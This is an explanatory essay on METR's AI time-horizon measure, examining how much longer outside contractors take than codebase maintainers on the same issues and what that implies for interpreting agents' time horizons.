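# Codebase familiarity in human time baselines: how much longer outsiders take than maintainers, and what this means for AI time horizons

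## How is human time used to measure AI agents, and whose time is it?

A software project's code is called its codebase. Programmers keep it in a repository, a shared store of files that records every change. An issue is a written request that describes a bug to fix or a feature to add. A pull request (PR) is a set of proposed edits that others review before they are added to the repository. Maintainers, who work on a repository regularly and decide which pull requests to accept, may have read and rewritten the same files for years. An outside contributor starts with the text of the issue and whatever they can learn from the files.

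An AI agent is a language model joined to a program, called a scaffold, that lets the model run commands, edit files and read the results until it submits an answer. Researchers often express what an agent can do in human time, meaning how long a skilled person needs for the tasks the agent can complete. The best-known measure of this kind is the "time horizon", which METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025). METR wanted a scale that would outlast any single benchmark, since models now quickly reach the ceiling of each new one, and that could cover both very weak and very strong models. GPT-2, from 2019, has a horizon of 2 seconds, and o3, from 2025, has one of 110 minutes. The paper also cautions that a horizon always depends on the skill and prior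 knowledge of the people who supplied the times.

### The time rating and the fitted curve

METR times skilled professionals, whom it calls baseliners, as they attempt each task. The task's time rating is the geometric mean of the successful times (the nth root of the product of n times). The geometric mean suits these data because human completion times vary by ratios, so taking twice as long as usual is about as common as taking half as long. Kwa and colleagues also found that it predicted AI models' results better than the ordinary average did.

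Next, agents attempt the same tasks several times each, and METR counts every attempt as a pass or a failure. Then it fits a curve for each agent:

p = σ(β(log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

Here p is the probability that the agent succeeds on a task, and t is the task's time rating. The logistic function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and turns 0 into one half. The fit supplies h and β. The agent's 50% time horizon is h, because the bracket is zero when t = h, which makes p one half. The slope β sets how fast p falls as tasks get longer.

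The numbers in this example are invented. Four baseliners try to fix a bug. Three succeed, in 40, 60 and 90 minutes, and the fourth gives up after three hours. The bug's time rating is the cube root of 40 × 60 × 90 (216,000), or 60 minutes. The failed attempt is not counted. If an agent has h = 120 minutes and β = 1, its predicted chance of fixing this bug is σ(log 120 − log 60) = σ(0.69), or about 67%. Its chance is 50% on a task rated at two hours and 20% on one rated at eight hours. The same curve gives horizons at other levels of reliability. The 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β), or 30 minutes for this agent.

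In practice, METR starts from the ratings, passes and failures, and finds the h and β that make those results most likely. Similar tasks are grouped into families, such as crosswords of different sizes, and each task in a family of n tasks is weighted by 1/√n so that large families don't dominate the result. Kwa and colleagues then compared each model's horizon with its release date and found that the horizon had doubled about every 207 days from 2019 to 2025. When METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models on a larger set of tasks in January 2026, the doubling time for models released since 2023 was 131 days.

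The formula assumes that equal steps in log t are equal steps in difficulty for the agent, so going from 3 to 30 minutes should add as much difficulty as going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this by estimating the shape of the relation from data on 228 tasks and 26 AI models. They found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes of human time, while a straight line in log time fits fairly well elsewhere. The step from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much smaller in difficulty than the step from 30 minutes to 5 hours, whoever's time is measured.

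The formula depends only on the ratio of h to t, so the horizon depends on how fast the people being timed work. Suppose the three successful baseliners in the example, and everyone else METR timed, had worked four times faster. Every t would be a quarter as long, the agent's passes and failures would stay the same, and the fitted h would be 30 minutes instead of 120.

### The tasks

METR drew its tasks from three suites. Software Atomic Actions (SWAA) has the shortest tasks, each a single step of a programmer's work, such as picking the file most likely to hold a password or completing one word of code. HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks) covers software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning. Its tasks include fixing the input files of a molecular simulation (9 minutes), writing a script that converts data between two formats using only a set of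 examples as a guide (56 minutes), and making a trading simulator run 30 times faster on a graphics processor (8 hours). RE-Bench consists of open-ended problems in machine-learning research engineering, such as recovering the performance of a deliberately corrupted language model.

| Suite | Tasks, 2025 | Tasks, 2026 | Human time | Who worked against the clock | Source of the time rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
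| SWAA | 66 | 66 | 1–30 seconds | METR employees | Measured times |
| HCAST | 97 | 157 | 1 minute–30 hours | Outside contractors | Measured times, or a researcher's estimate where no one succeeded or no one tried |
| RE-Bench | 7 | 5 | 8 hours | Outside contractors | Fixed at 8 hours |

RE-Bench gave its human baseliners eight hours to score as high as they could, rather than timing how long they took to finish a task. Their average score is the mark an agent has to reach.

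The estimates in the HCAST row covered 21 tasks in 2025. By January 2026, METR had 31 tasks rated at eight hours or more and measured human times for only 5 of them, so the ratings that determine the strongest models' time horizons are mostly researchers' judgments of how long someone would take. Long tasks have become more important since then. METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds more open-ended tasks and tasks that should take people far longer than those in the original suite, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The update also has an appendix on difficulty estimation and baselining.

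### The people on the clock

The contractors are professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. They have about five years of relevant experience on average, and most attended one of the world's top 100 universities. According to METR's measurements page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, they generally get the same instructions, tools and permissions as the agents, and METR asks them to finish as quickly as possible. On HCAST they work in the same computing environment as the agents, and METR records their screens and audio to catch cheating. HCAST forbids AI tools, whereas RE-Bench allowed them, which may have raised the human scores on RE-Bench.

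METR also pays baseliners to hurry, with a bonus for success and a further bonus for beating other baseliners' times. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that a contractor who doubts they will finish therefore earns more by guessing or quitting early and moving to another task. Of roughly 460 attempts on the HCAST tasks, 286 were kept as successful baselines. On the longer tasks, often fewer than half of the attempts succeed. Only successes count toward a task's time rating, so the rating reflects the people who happened to find the task manageable. Kwa and colleagues therefore suspect that their ratings for long tasks are too low.

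Other errors have the opposite effect. In a March note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) estimated that 80% of individual attempts fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates within a factor of four. With that much error, the tasks rated longest are disproportionately ones rated too long by chance. Correcting for this might lower the best models' 50% horizons by about 30%, although METR could not rule out any reduction from zero to 60%.

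*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis posted on the forum LessWrong, also found that time horizons are sensitive to the human times used. Accounting for failed attempts raised horizons by 28–47%. A systematic error in the human times as large as the typical variation between people changed horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant. The reanalysis could not test whether METR assigns its stronger baseliners to its harder tasks, a possible bias that could also change the doubling time.

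Hiring more contractors would reduce the random error in human time baselines, but not an error that all the contractors share. The obvious candidate for a shared error is that they are all outsiders to the codebase.

### Context, and why METR tried to remove it

METR calls what outsiders lack "context", which Kwa and colleagues define as information that experienced employees use to complete a task but that the task description leaves out and most outside experts do not have. Their example is a maintainer fixing a bug in a software package. The maintainer can guess at the cause from experience with past bugs, find the faulty lines because they know the codebase, and decide whether a quick patch will do or a more thorough repair is needed because they know what the organisation cares about. A newcomer may be a better programmer and still lack this knowledge. Below, a high-context person has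 such knowledge and a low-context person, such as a newly hired contractor, does not.

METR designed its task suite to require as little context as possible, partly for practical reasons. It wanted separate tasks that a person could reliably finish within a time limit, and these need far less background than a typical task from the middle of a long project. Software also has to score the results automatically, so the instructions must state exactly what counts as success. METR checked that the instructions were sufficient by having at least one person complete each task.

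The other reason is fairness. An agent begins a task with no memory of the project, the people or past design discussions. Compared with a maintainer, it would do worse partly because it lacked information nobody had given it, and a poor result would be hard to interpret. METR says it makes its tasks self-contained and well specified so that they are fair to both agents and humans. It accepts that a two-hour task therefore means two hours for someone like a new hire or a freelancer.

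That design reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it. When METR's staff watched recordings of 50 baseline attempts, they found that baseliners still spent over a quarter of their time reminding themselves of relevant information, such as how to forward a network port. Some HCAST tasks also sit inside large real codebases. One requires fixing a subtle bug in PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, and a PyTorch maintainer would very likely need less time than a contractor who had never seen the code. Kwa and colleagues think their baseliners are probably much more able than the average software engineer, which would shorten the time ratings, while the missing context lengthens them. Which effect is larger cannot be determined from the suite alone.

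SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real issues from open-source projects, uses a different reference person from METR's. Its time estimates are for an engineer who has already spent a few hours getting to know the codebase. This hypothetical engineer knows the code better than METR's contractor but less well than a maintainer, so the same issue can have quite different lengths under the two conventions.

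For work inside an organisation, the natural comparison is with the person who would otherwise do it, who usually knows the code. METR has compared maintainers and contractors on a handful of issues from one of its own repositories, where contractors took 5 to 18 times as long. METR tried to remove the need for context from the suite's tasks, but not from those issues. Timing people who knew the code might therefore change the suite's ratings by much less, though on tasks like the PyTorch bug the difference might be comparable.

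## What happened when contractors and maintainers were timed on the same issues?

The direct evidence for a gap comes from an appendix to the paper that introduced the time horizon. METR has times for both a contractor and a maintainer on four tasks from one of its own repositories. The maintainers took 5, 20, 5 and 5 minutes, while the contractors took 81, 113, 69 and 93 minutes.

Kwa and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether agents do as well on ordinary work, where requests are brief and the code has a history, as on the self-contained tasks of the main suite. They took five issues that METR's staff had resolved as part of their jobs, all from an internal repository used for analysing evaluation results. The issues were "uncontaminated", meaning that their solutions should not have been in the models' training data. Kwa and colleagues gave the issues to agents built on three models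 from 2024: GPT-4o, the newer version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and o1. For comparison, they had the maintainers' times, and they asked their contractors to try some of the same issues.

### Six tasks, four comparisons

METR split one of the five issues into two tasks, which makes six in all.

| Task | Maintainer's time (minutes) | Contractor's time (minutes) | Contractor's score | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
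| Issue 1 | 5 | 81 | 1 | 16 times |
| Issue 8 | 20 | 113 | 0.25 | about 5.5 times |
| Issue 9, part 1 | 235 | none recorded | – | – |
| Issue 9, part 2 | 5 | 69, on a slight variant of the task | 1 | 14 times |
| Issue 10 | 20 | none recorded | – | – |
| Issue 11 | 5 | 93 | 0.75 | 18.6 times |

Maintainers reviewed the finished work as they would a pull request and gave it a score of 0, 0.25, 0.75 or 1. The slowdown is the contractor's time divided by the maintainer's.

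Kwa and colleagues report that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers, but give no average. The geometric mean of the four slowdowns is about 12. In total, the contractors took 356 minutes and the maintainers 35, a ratio of about 10. In a comment on the paper, Samuel Albanie also settled on roughly 10 as a rule of thumb, given the small sample.

If these four issues were a random sample from this repository, a standard 95% confidence interval for the true average slowdown would run from about 5x to about 29x. The experiment is good evidence that the gap exists, since even the smallest of the four slowdowns is more than fivefold, but four issues are too few to distinguish a sixfold gap from a twentyfold one.

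### What the issues asked for

The repository processes its data in a pipeline, a chain of programs in which each stage reads files that earlier stages wrote. In Issue 1, one stage lacked the step that creates a folder. A maintainer added the step in five minutes. The contractor took 81 minutes and earned full marks. Typing the fix takes only a small part of 81 minutes, so the contractor must have spent most of the time finding out how the pipeline works and where the step belonged.

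Kwa and colleagues quote a question from the baseliners: "what is DVC?" DVC (Data Version Control) is a tool that tracks data files and the stages that produce them. A very good programmer may never have used it, and a pipeline built on it is hard to follow without knowing what it does.

Issue 8 was a terse request about bootstrapping, which estimates how uncertain a result is by recalculating it on many random resamples of the data. For its time horizons, METR randomly draws task families, then tasks within those families, then attempts at those tasks, and repeats this 10,000 times to get a confidence interval. Someone who works with that analysis every week can fill in what a one-line request leaves out, but an outsider has to remember the method, find the code that applies it and guess what the person who wrote the request meant. The baseliners' questions included "what is bootstrapping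 again?" The contractor on Issue 8 worked for 113 minutes, longer than any of the others, and scored only 0.25.

Issue 11 asked for simple comments (notes for human readers that the computer ignores) in ten Python files. It was the simplest issue for the maintainers, who took less than five minutes. The contractor took 93 minutes and scored 0.75. This is the largest slowdown of the four, even though the task involves hardly any programming. It does require knowing what the ten files are for, which a maintainer already knows but a contractor presumably has to learn by reading them all.

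### Did contractor time predict the agents' results?

The agents did even worse on Issue 11, which none of them completed in 30 runs. But they consistently succeeded on the missing folder.

The agents worked mainly with Python and the command line. METR ran GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in its basic scaffold, in which the model issues one command, sees the result and issues the next. METR used a different scaffold for o1, which had seemed to struggle with using tools. In that scaffold, the model drafts a plan and proposes six commands, three that follow the plan and three that ignore it. The model then scores all six, and the scaffold runs the highest-scoring one.

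Kwa and colleagues compared the agents' results on these issues with their success rates on tasks of similar length in the main suite, using either the maintainer's time or the contractor's time as the length of each issue. They concluded that the agents did worse than the maintainers' times would predict, and about as well as the contractors' times would.

The fitted curve from the previous section shows how much the two predictions differ. When its slope β is 1, the chance of success is h / (h + t), where h is the agent's time horizon and t is the length of the task. A slope of 1 is roughly right for these models, because their 80% horizons are four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons, which corresponds to slopes of about 0.8 to 1. The table applies this formula to the three agents' horizons from the main suite.

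| Agent | 50% time horizon | Predicted success on Issue 1 or 11, by maintainer's time (5 minutes) | Predicted success on Issue 1, by contractor's time (81 minutes) | Predicted success on Issue 11, by contractor's time (93 minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9 minutes | 65% | 10% | 9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new) | 29 minutes | 85% | 26% | 24% |
| o1 | 39 minutes | 89% | 33% | 30% |

The maintainer's time on Issue 11 is a very poor predictor of the agents' results. It implies a success chance of at least 65% on every run, which would make 30 failures in a row practically impossible, yet all 30 runs failed. The contractor's time is a much better predictor but still too optimistic, since it implies three to nine successes, depending on which agents made the runs. Part of the reason is probably that runs on the same task are not independent. In the main suite, models tend to fail on the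 same tasks, and tasks with the same human time vary a lot in how hard they are for models. If Issue 11 is unusually hard for models given its human time, that lowers the chance of success on all 30 runs.

On Issue 1, by contrast, the agents succeeded consistently, as the maintainer's time of five minutes would suggest, although the contractor's time predicted a success rate of only 10% to 33%. The two issues took maintainers five minutes each and contractors 81 and 93 minutes, so no measure of human time could have shown in advance that agents would reliably complete one and never the other.

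The claim that contractor time is the better predictor therefore applies to the set of issues as a whole, and there is very little evidence for it. The first version of the paper cautiously described the agents' performance as "not inconsistent" with the curves from the main suite if contractor time is the measure of length, which seems about right for the evidence.

The maintainers' times also could not have predicted difficulty for AI well because five of the six fall between 2 and 30 minutes, the range in which Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty for AI hardly rises with length. Their finding is about METR's ratings, which mostly come from contractors, but if it also holds for maintainers' times, a 5-minute issue and a 20-minute issue should be about equally hard for an agent. The contractors' times are all above 30 minutes, where difficulty does rise with length.

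Contractors and agents both did worse than maintainers, but for different reasons. According to Kwa and colleagues, the contractors often lacked knowledge of the tools and techniques in the codebase. The models consistently had that knowledge (GPT-4o can explain DVC and bootstrapping, for example), but they seemed to struggle with the larger context of a real codebase. The contractor took 81 minutes on Issue 1 partly because they had to learn something the model already knew, which may be why that time made the issue look much harder for agents than it was.

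It is less clear what went wrong on Issue 11, but failures on the main suite might explain it. METR examined 32 failed o1 runs there, and half ended because the agent gave up or submitted too early, often before it had looked at all the code it needed. Models also tended to assume that they knew how to do a task and to look for information only after a first attempt had failed. An agent with that habit would do badly on a job that requires reading ten files and describing each accurately, because nothing breaks if a comment is wrong. This explanation is a guess, and 30 runs of three old models aren't enough to test it.

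If contractors and agents fail for different reasons, the agreement between contractor time and agent success may be partly a coincidence. It could weaken once contractors know the tools or agents get better at navigating codebases.

### Which clock should METR have used?

Kwa and colleagues concluded that time horizons may correspond better to the work of a low-context person than to that of a high-context one. The blog post *Two red-team critiques of METR's research on long tasks* argues that they should have gone further and concluded that METR's main results measure the wrong thing. According to the post, most software development is high-context, so people who want to know when AI will automate programming jobs need to know how AI compares with programmers who have that context. The post proposes that, if resources permit, METR replace HCAST with tasks that need as much context as an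 average software job, and time people who have that context.

The objection is a good one if we want to know when agents can take over an employee's work. Making tasks self-contained does not answer it, because this removes the employee's advantage from the comparison but employees still have it in their actual jobs.

But the experiment also shows a drawback of the proposal. On Issue 11, a scale based on maintainers' minutes would have predicted that agents would succeed most of the time, but they failed every time. A scale can be based on the right person's time and still be a poor guide to what agents can do. Prediction matters a great deal to Kwa and colleagues, because the point of the time horizon is to fit a curve through many tasks and many models, while the critic is concerned with what the number means to an employer. METR has kept using contractors' times, so employers have to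 convert them to maintainers' times themselves.

### Graders needed to know the code too

METR couldn't rely on automatic tests to score these issues, as it does for its main suite, so people scored each solution as if it were a pull request. The solutions came from maintainers, contractors and agents. METR tried both contractors and the repository's maintainers as graders, and compared how well the graders within each group agreed.

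Maintainers agreed with one another much more than contractors did. The correlation between two maintainers' scores was 88–91%, compared with 50–60% for contractors. Maintainers were also faster, averaging 3.5 minutes per solution against 8 for contractors. This ratio of 2.3 is far smaller than the ratio for doing the work, probably because someone reading a solution doesn't have to find the relevant lines.

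The maintainers' high agreement shows that they shared a standard, but not that it was the right one for this purpose. Maintainers share project conventions, and someone who has never seen them can write correct code and still lose marks. If that happened here, it would have lowered the scores of both contractors and agents. This is arguably a strength in a study of real work, because a real pull request has to be accepted by the same maintainers.

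Kwa and colleagues recorded grading times because an agent saves money only if running it and checking its work costs less than having the maintainer do the job. Suppose an agent succeeds half the time and a maintainer reviews every attempt. At 3.5 minutes per review, each acceptable solution takes seven minutes of the maintainer's time, more than the five minutes that Issue 1 or Issue 11 takes to do by hand. The real figure for those two would be somewhat lower, because easier issues were generally much quicker to grade, but the saving is still small or negative before counting the cost of the model. A manager whose alternative is a contractor taking 80 or 90 minutes per issue would see the same agent as a bargain. METR planned to combine grading effort, model cost and success rate into a single measure of cost, and expected the balance to shift as agents became cheaper.

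### How much weight the ratios can bear

METR's time ratings for its main suite count only successful attempts, a rule that would exclude some of these times. The contractor on Issue 8 earned 0.25, which is a failure by any reasonable threshold, and the one on Issue 11 earned 0.75. The contractor on part 2 of Issue 9 earned full marks, but on a slight variant of the task. Issue 1, with a slowdown of 16, is the only case in which a contractor earned full marks on the same task as the maintainer.

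Incomplete work makes the measured gap too small, if anything. The contractor on Issue 8 stopped after 113 minutes without an acceptable solution, so the true slowdown there is more than 5.5. Issue 8 also lowers the average, because it is the only issue with a slowdown below 14. The geometric mean of the other three is about 16.

The maintainers' times look rounded. All six are multiples of five, which would be unlikely if someone had timed them with a stopwatch, and none of the contractors' times is. Rounding hardly matters for a time of 235 minutes but matters a lot for a time of 5, and three of the four comparisons divide by a maintainer time of 5 minutes. The average slowdown would be a factor of 18 if those three jobs took three minutes each, and 9 if they took eight. The paper says that maintainers needed less than five minutes for Issue 11, so at least one of the 5-minute times seems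 too high. Maintainers who give times from memory may also leave out the minutes they spent thinking about the problem or opening the pull request, which would make the gap look larger than it is.

Only one contractor was also timed on each issue, and by METR's error estimate a single attempt can easily be off by a factor of two or more. The highest slowdown in the table is only 3.4 times the lowest, so chance differences between the four contractors could account for nearly all of the variation between issues. The smaller slowdown on Issue 8 than on Issue 11 is therefore weak evidence of a real difference. Chance is a much less likely explanation for the gap between contractors and maintainers, because all four contractors would have had to be unusually slow, by a factor of five or more.

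In the comparison, the whole gap counts as the effect of familiarity, but the two groups may also differ in skill, which is harder to rule out. Given how METR recruits and pays its contractors, they are unlikely to be careless or weak programmers. But METR's employees were hired through a process that probably favours people who are good at exactly this kind of work, as Albanie points out in a footnote. METR (2026) also says, in a January note on the limitations of time horizons, that top engineers, such as employees of AI labs, would be faster than its baseliner pool. An outsider who knew statistics well would not have needed to ask "What is bootstrapping again?" So only part of the slowdown comes from never having seen this particular repository.

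METR could separate these effects better by timing its own engineers on someone else's repository, or by timing the same contractors again after a month on METR's. Albanie asks for a similar, detailed study comparing the time people spend on onboarding with the time they spend on the task. He thinks the tenfold difference is mostly onboarding time, which maintainers have already spent and spread over many issues, while contractors have to spend it during the task.

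The wording of the issues probably adds to the gap as well. Maintainers write issues for each other, so a request like Issue 8 can leave out background that its readers already know. Some of the contractor's 113 minutes must have gone on working out what the request meant. In a normal job, a newcomer would ask a colleague and have an answer in two minutes. This is still context in METR's sense, but a few extra sentences in the issue could have supplied it, unlike a year's experience of the code. METR's *Research Update* (2025), a later experiment with agents on real issues, also raises the concern that issues may not contain enough context to solve them.

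The working conditions may have differed too. METR's human baselines run on Vivaria, its evaluation platform, while the maintainers did these issues as part of their normal work, presumably on their own computers with everything already set up. A contractor would lose some time getting used to an unfamiliar machine. That probably accounts for only a small part of an 80-minute difference, but on a five-minute task, ten extra minutes would add 2 to the slowdown ratio.

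The largest gap in the data is that no contractor time exists for the longest task, part 1 of Issue 9. It took the maintainers 235 of the 290 minutes they spent on all six tasks. Issue 10 has no contractor time either. The four tasks that can be compared took the maintainers 35 minutes in total, or 12% of their time, and none took them more than 20 minutes. If a contractor took 12 times as long as the maintainers on the longest task, it would take 47 hours, which would be expensive to measure. We can't tell from the four short tasks whether a contractor would need that long, because they don't show whether the slowdown is a constant ratio or a fixed amount of extra time.

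All of the issues also came from a single repository, owned by a small research organisation. Such code often has little documentation because the few people who use it can ask each other. A large open-source project with written guides for contributors might be easier for an outsider to work on, or its size might make it harder.

### Newer agents and later studies

The agents in the experiment are now very old. On the main suite, o1 had a horizon of 39 minutes. According to METR's January note, horizons grew about sixfold in the nine months after the paper came out. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports a 50% horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. At 12 hours and the same slope of 1, the curve predicts that an agent would complete a 93-minute task 89% of the time. Such an agent should therefore complete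 Issue 11 on most attempts, if contractor time is the right measure of its length. This test would cost little to run, and it would be useful because a model with a 12-hour horizon that still failed to write comments in ten files would show that contractor time misses something important about work in a real codebase.

No one seems to have published such a test or repeated the human comparison with more people. The human times may also be out of date. A contractor today could ask a language model what DVC is and get a good answer in seconds, so the gap between contractors and maintainers may have narrowed on issues where unfamiliar tools caused most of the delay.

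METR's nearest follow-up, the *Research Update* of August 2025, gave agents 18 real tasks from two large open-source repositories. METR prepared a working environment for each task so that an agent could start right away, as a maintainer could. The agents often wrote working code that was hard to use as it was because of problems with test coverage, formatting or general quality. In a comment on the results, METR's author warned against taking the absolute numbers too seriously because the study was small.

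METR used maintainers as graders again in March 2026, when four active maintainers from three of the repositories behind SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests and decided whether they would accept each one or ask for more work (METR, 2026). That sample is much larger than the handful of issues in the 2025 appendix, but the study measured the quality of the agents' work, so the four pairs of times from METR's own repository are still its only direct comparison of a contractor and a maintainer on the same issue.

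## What does a maintainer know that saves the time, and how long does it take to learn?

METR's four pairs of times give each person's total, such as 81 minutes for a contractor and 5 for a maintainer, but not how the contractors spent the extra hour or more. The extra time is what an outsider spends learning the code, the tools and the team's conventions, before or during the work. Someone could remove some of it in an afternoon by writing a clearer issue or setting up a computer with everything installed. The rest shrinks only as the outsider spends weeks or months on the project.

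### The parts of the entry cost

Suppose that a maintainer of an online shop's code receives an issue that reads "Some invoices show the wrong date." The repair turns out to be one line, and she makes it in ten minutes. A contractor who has never seen the repository gets the same issue and needs the whole morning. (The shop is invented.)

The contractor spends part of the morning reading instructions to learn what counts as finished and how to hand it in, which the maintainer already knows from opening hundreds of pull requests in this repository. METR staff roughly measured this time by reviewing 50 recorded baselines. On tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, baseliners spent between 25% and 75% of their time reading instructions or working out how to submit correctly, or 2.5 to 7.5 minutes of a ten-minute task. Kwa and colleagues describe this as a fixed overhead unrelated to the task's difficulty,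 and warn that it makes the times for short tasks hard to interpret. They removed it only from the SWAA tasks, which last seconds, by starting the timer after the person had read the general instructions.

The top of that range, three quarters of a 15-minute task, is about 11 minutes. On METR's internal issues, the contractors took 64 to 93 minutes longer than the maintainers. If reading instructions took about as long on those issues, it explains less than a fifth of the difference on any of them.

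Before changing anything, the shop's contractor also has to install a database, load some sample invoices and find the command that runs the tests. The maintainer did all this years ago. In a company, a newcomer may also have to wait for permission to use the systems. *Ramp-up Journey of New Hires* (Rastogi, Thummalapenta and colleagues), a study of eight product groups at Microsoft, lists trying to get access and permissions among the things that make new hires less productive.

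METR's Issue 1, the missing folder, shows how much unfamiliar tools can matter. The issue text was an error message that gave the path of the missing file, the pipeline stage that had failed and the command that was running. The contractor therefore had most of the information needed to locate the fault, but still had to learn enough about DVC to reproduce the failure and check a repair.

Some of what looks like learning is remembering. In the 50 recordings, baseliners spent over a quarter of their time on it, on longer tasks as well as short ones. A maintainer who uses the same commands every week doesn't need to look them up. If the contractor on Issue 1 spent a quarter of the time this way, that would be about 20 minutes. Subtracting that and 11 minutes for instructions from the 76 extra minutes leaves about 45 for learning this repository. The split is very rough, since METR's review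 covered tasks designed to need little context.

When people talk about knowing a codebase, they usually mean knowing where to find things in it. A search for "invoice date" in the shop's repository might return sixty files, including the web page that displays invoices, the program that emails them and several reports. The maintainer knows that a single function sets the date and that everything else copies it. Xia, Bao and colleagues, in *Measuring Program Comprehension*, recorded professional developers at work and replayed some of their longest reading sessions. One developer was looking for a bug in stock exchange software, in which a general class (a template for a kind of object) had separate versions for China, the US, India and Singapore. He had to read the general class and then the versions built on it before he found the faulty one. Another spent 30 minutes on a single class of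 more than 2,000 lines, looking for a bug.

A skilled outsider can read any one function about as fast as a maintainer can, but doesn't know how the functions fit together. In *Understanding Large-Scale Software Systems*, Levy and Feitelson argue that understanding a system is a different activity from understanding code, based on interviews with experienced developers, architects and managers, followed by a survey. Most laboratory research has used short snippets, so we can learn little from it about the understanding a newcomer to a repository has to build.

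Maintainers also save time by remembering past bugs. The shop's maintainer remembers that last spring some delivery dates were a day off because the server used London time for customers in Australia. She checks where the affected customers live and has her answer within a minute. The contractor has to reproduce the bug and follow the date from function to function to find where it changes. *Faster but Not Wiser* (2025) traces these two ways of reading a program, called top-down and bottom-up, to Brooks in 1977 and Letovsky in 1987. A top-down reader guesses what the program does and looks for code that would confirm the guess, while a bottom-up reader builds an explanation from the lines of code. People switch between the two repeatedly, but a maintainer has more past cases to base guesses on. Old issues and the notes attached to past changes contain some of this history, although an outsider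 has to know what to search for.

A contractor who doesn't know the shop's conventions loses time after fixing the bug. Suppose all the shop's code converts dates through one shared function and every change to billing needs a test. The contractor writes a working conversion by hand, and the reviewer sends it back. The scores of the contractors on Issues 8 and 11 in METR's comparison would fit this kind of problem. One scored 0.25, which meant the code needed minor changes before maintainers could accept it, and the other scored 0.75, which meant they could accept it but had small complaints. Neither had misunderstood the job so badly that the work needed a fundamental redesign, which would have scored 0.

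Common conventions can also help an outsider, who may already know them from other projects. Maalej and colleagues observed and interviewed 28 software professionals and surveyed 1,477 others, and found that naming conventions and a common architecture make programs easier to understand, according to the review *Source Code Comprehension* (2023). Where a project has no conventions, its code is harder to understand even for its own developers. In one class that Xia and colleagues looked at, successive developers had created variables called "user_name", "UserName", "userName" and "User_Name", and a reader had to trace each one back to find out what it meant.

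The last thing an outsider has to learn is which fix the organisation wants. The shop may plan to replace its billing software in two months, in which case a quick patch is enough, or an auditor may need the old invoices corrected too. A contractor cannot learn either fact from the code. Issue 8 in METR's repository left out this kind of information. Its title was "Reweighting in bootstrapping", and its only sentence was "Currently the hierarchical bootstrapping does not reweight runs." It did not explain what the new weights should be or why anyone wanted them.

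These parts probably disappear at different speeds. Someone who has set up the tools for one issue has them for the next, but knowledge of past bugs builds up only as fast as bugs occur. An organisation's priorities change, so even a maintainer has to keep learning them.

### How much working time goes on understanding code?

Insiders spend most of their time understanding code, so outsiders are not the only ones who have to read it. Around the middle of 2016, Xia and colleagues followed 78 developers on seven projects at two Chinese outsourcing companies for two weeks each, a total of 3,148 working hours. The projects ranged from 0.3 to 11 million lines of code. Software logged every click and keystroke in web browsers, document editors and IDEs (integrated development environments, the programs in which developers write and run code). On average, the developers spent 58% of their time on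 understanding, 24% on navigation, such as searching and moving between files, 5% on editing, and 13% on everything else.

The 58% figure depends on how Xia and colleagues counted pauses. They treated any gap of between one second and five minutes without a click or keystroke as time spent understanding code. They checked this method against four hours of screen video from each of two developers, who labelled their own activities, and the two sets of percentages differed by at most 0.23 points. Even so, the method counts a two-minute pause to plan the next line, or to think about something unrelated, as time spent understanding code.

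Other estimates of the share of time spent understanding code vary widely. Ko and colleagues got about 35% from a controlled experiment with ten people, mostly students. Minelli and colleagues got 70% from 18 people, but more than 85% of their data came from three PhD students. *Empirical Study of Phased Model of Software Change* (2019) reports times for 34 changes. Understanding took a median of 50% of the total, but the share varied a lot between changes. The true share for ordinary professional work is probably around half, though the exact figure depends on what one counts.

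If a developer with the average working day in Xia's data could skip all understanding and navigation, and did everything else at the same speed, only 18% of the day's work would remain, making them about 5.4 times faster. But three of METR's four contractors were 14 to 19 times slower than a maintainer who presumably still had to read something. On Issue 1, if the contractor did the repair as fast as the maintainer, at least 76 of the 81 minutes (94%) went on something else. Fixing small issues in an unfamiliar repository is therefore very different from an ordinary working day, in which people mostly work on code they already partly know.

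Xia's developers already knew their projects. The researchers left out two new projects and removed one developer's data as noise because he had worked 96 hours in two weeks, compared with a median of 37 for all participants, to get familiar with a project he had just joined. His data would have been the most useful in the study for measuring how long it takes to learn a project. The 58% describes developers who had settled into their projects, so it doesn't measure how much longer an outsider would take.

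His absence also helps to explain why a problem that developers described in interviews was missing from their recorded work. Xia and colleagues interviewed ten of the developers about what makes understanding code slow, then looked for the same causes in 200 recorded sessions in which someone had spent more than 20 minutes trying to understand it. Half of the interviewees mentioned unfamiliarity with the business logic, meaning the rules of the trade that the software serves, and one called this very common among people who have just joined a project. It did not appear in any of the 200 sessions. The most frequent causes were missing or insufficient comments (46% of sessions), repeated web searches (42%), missing or unclear documents (40%) and meaningless names (38%), and some sessions had more than one cause. For example, a document on how to transfer funds was so short and unclear that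 one developer spent more than two hours on it.

Poor comments and names slow everyone down, but they should slow outsiders more, because a maintainer can remember what a variable with an unhelpful name like "br1" holds. This is one reason to expect the outsiders' slowdown to differ between repositories. When names and comments are clear, an outsider can learn more of what the maintainers know by reading the code.

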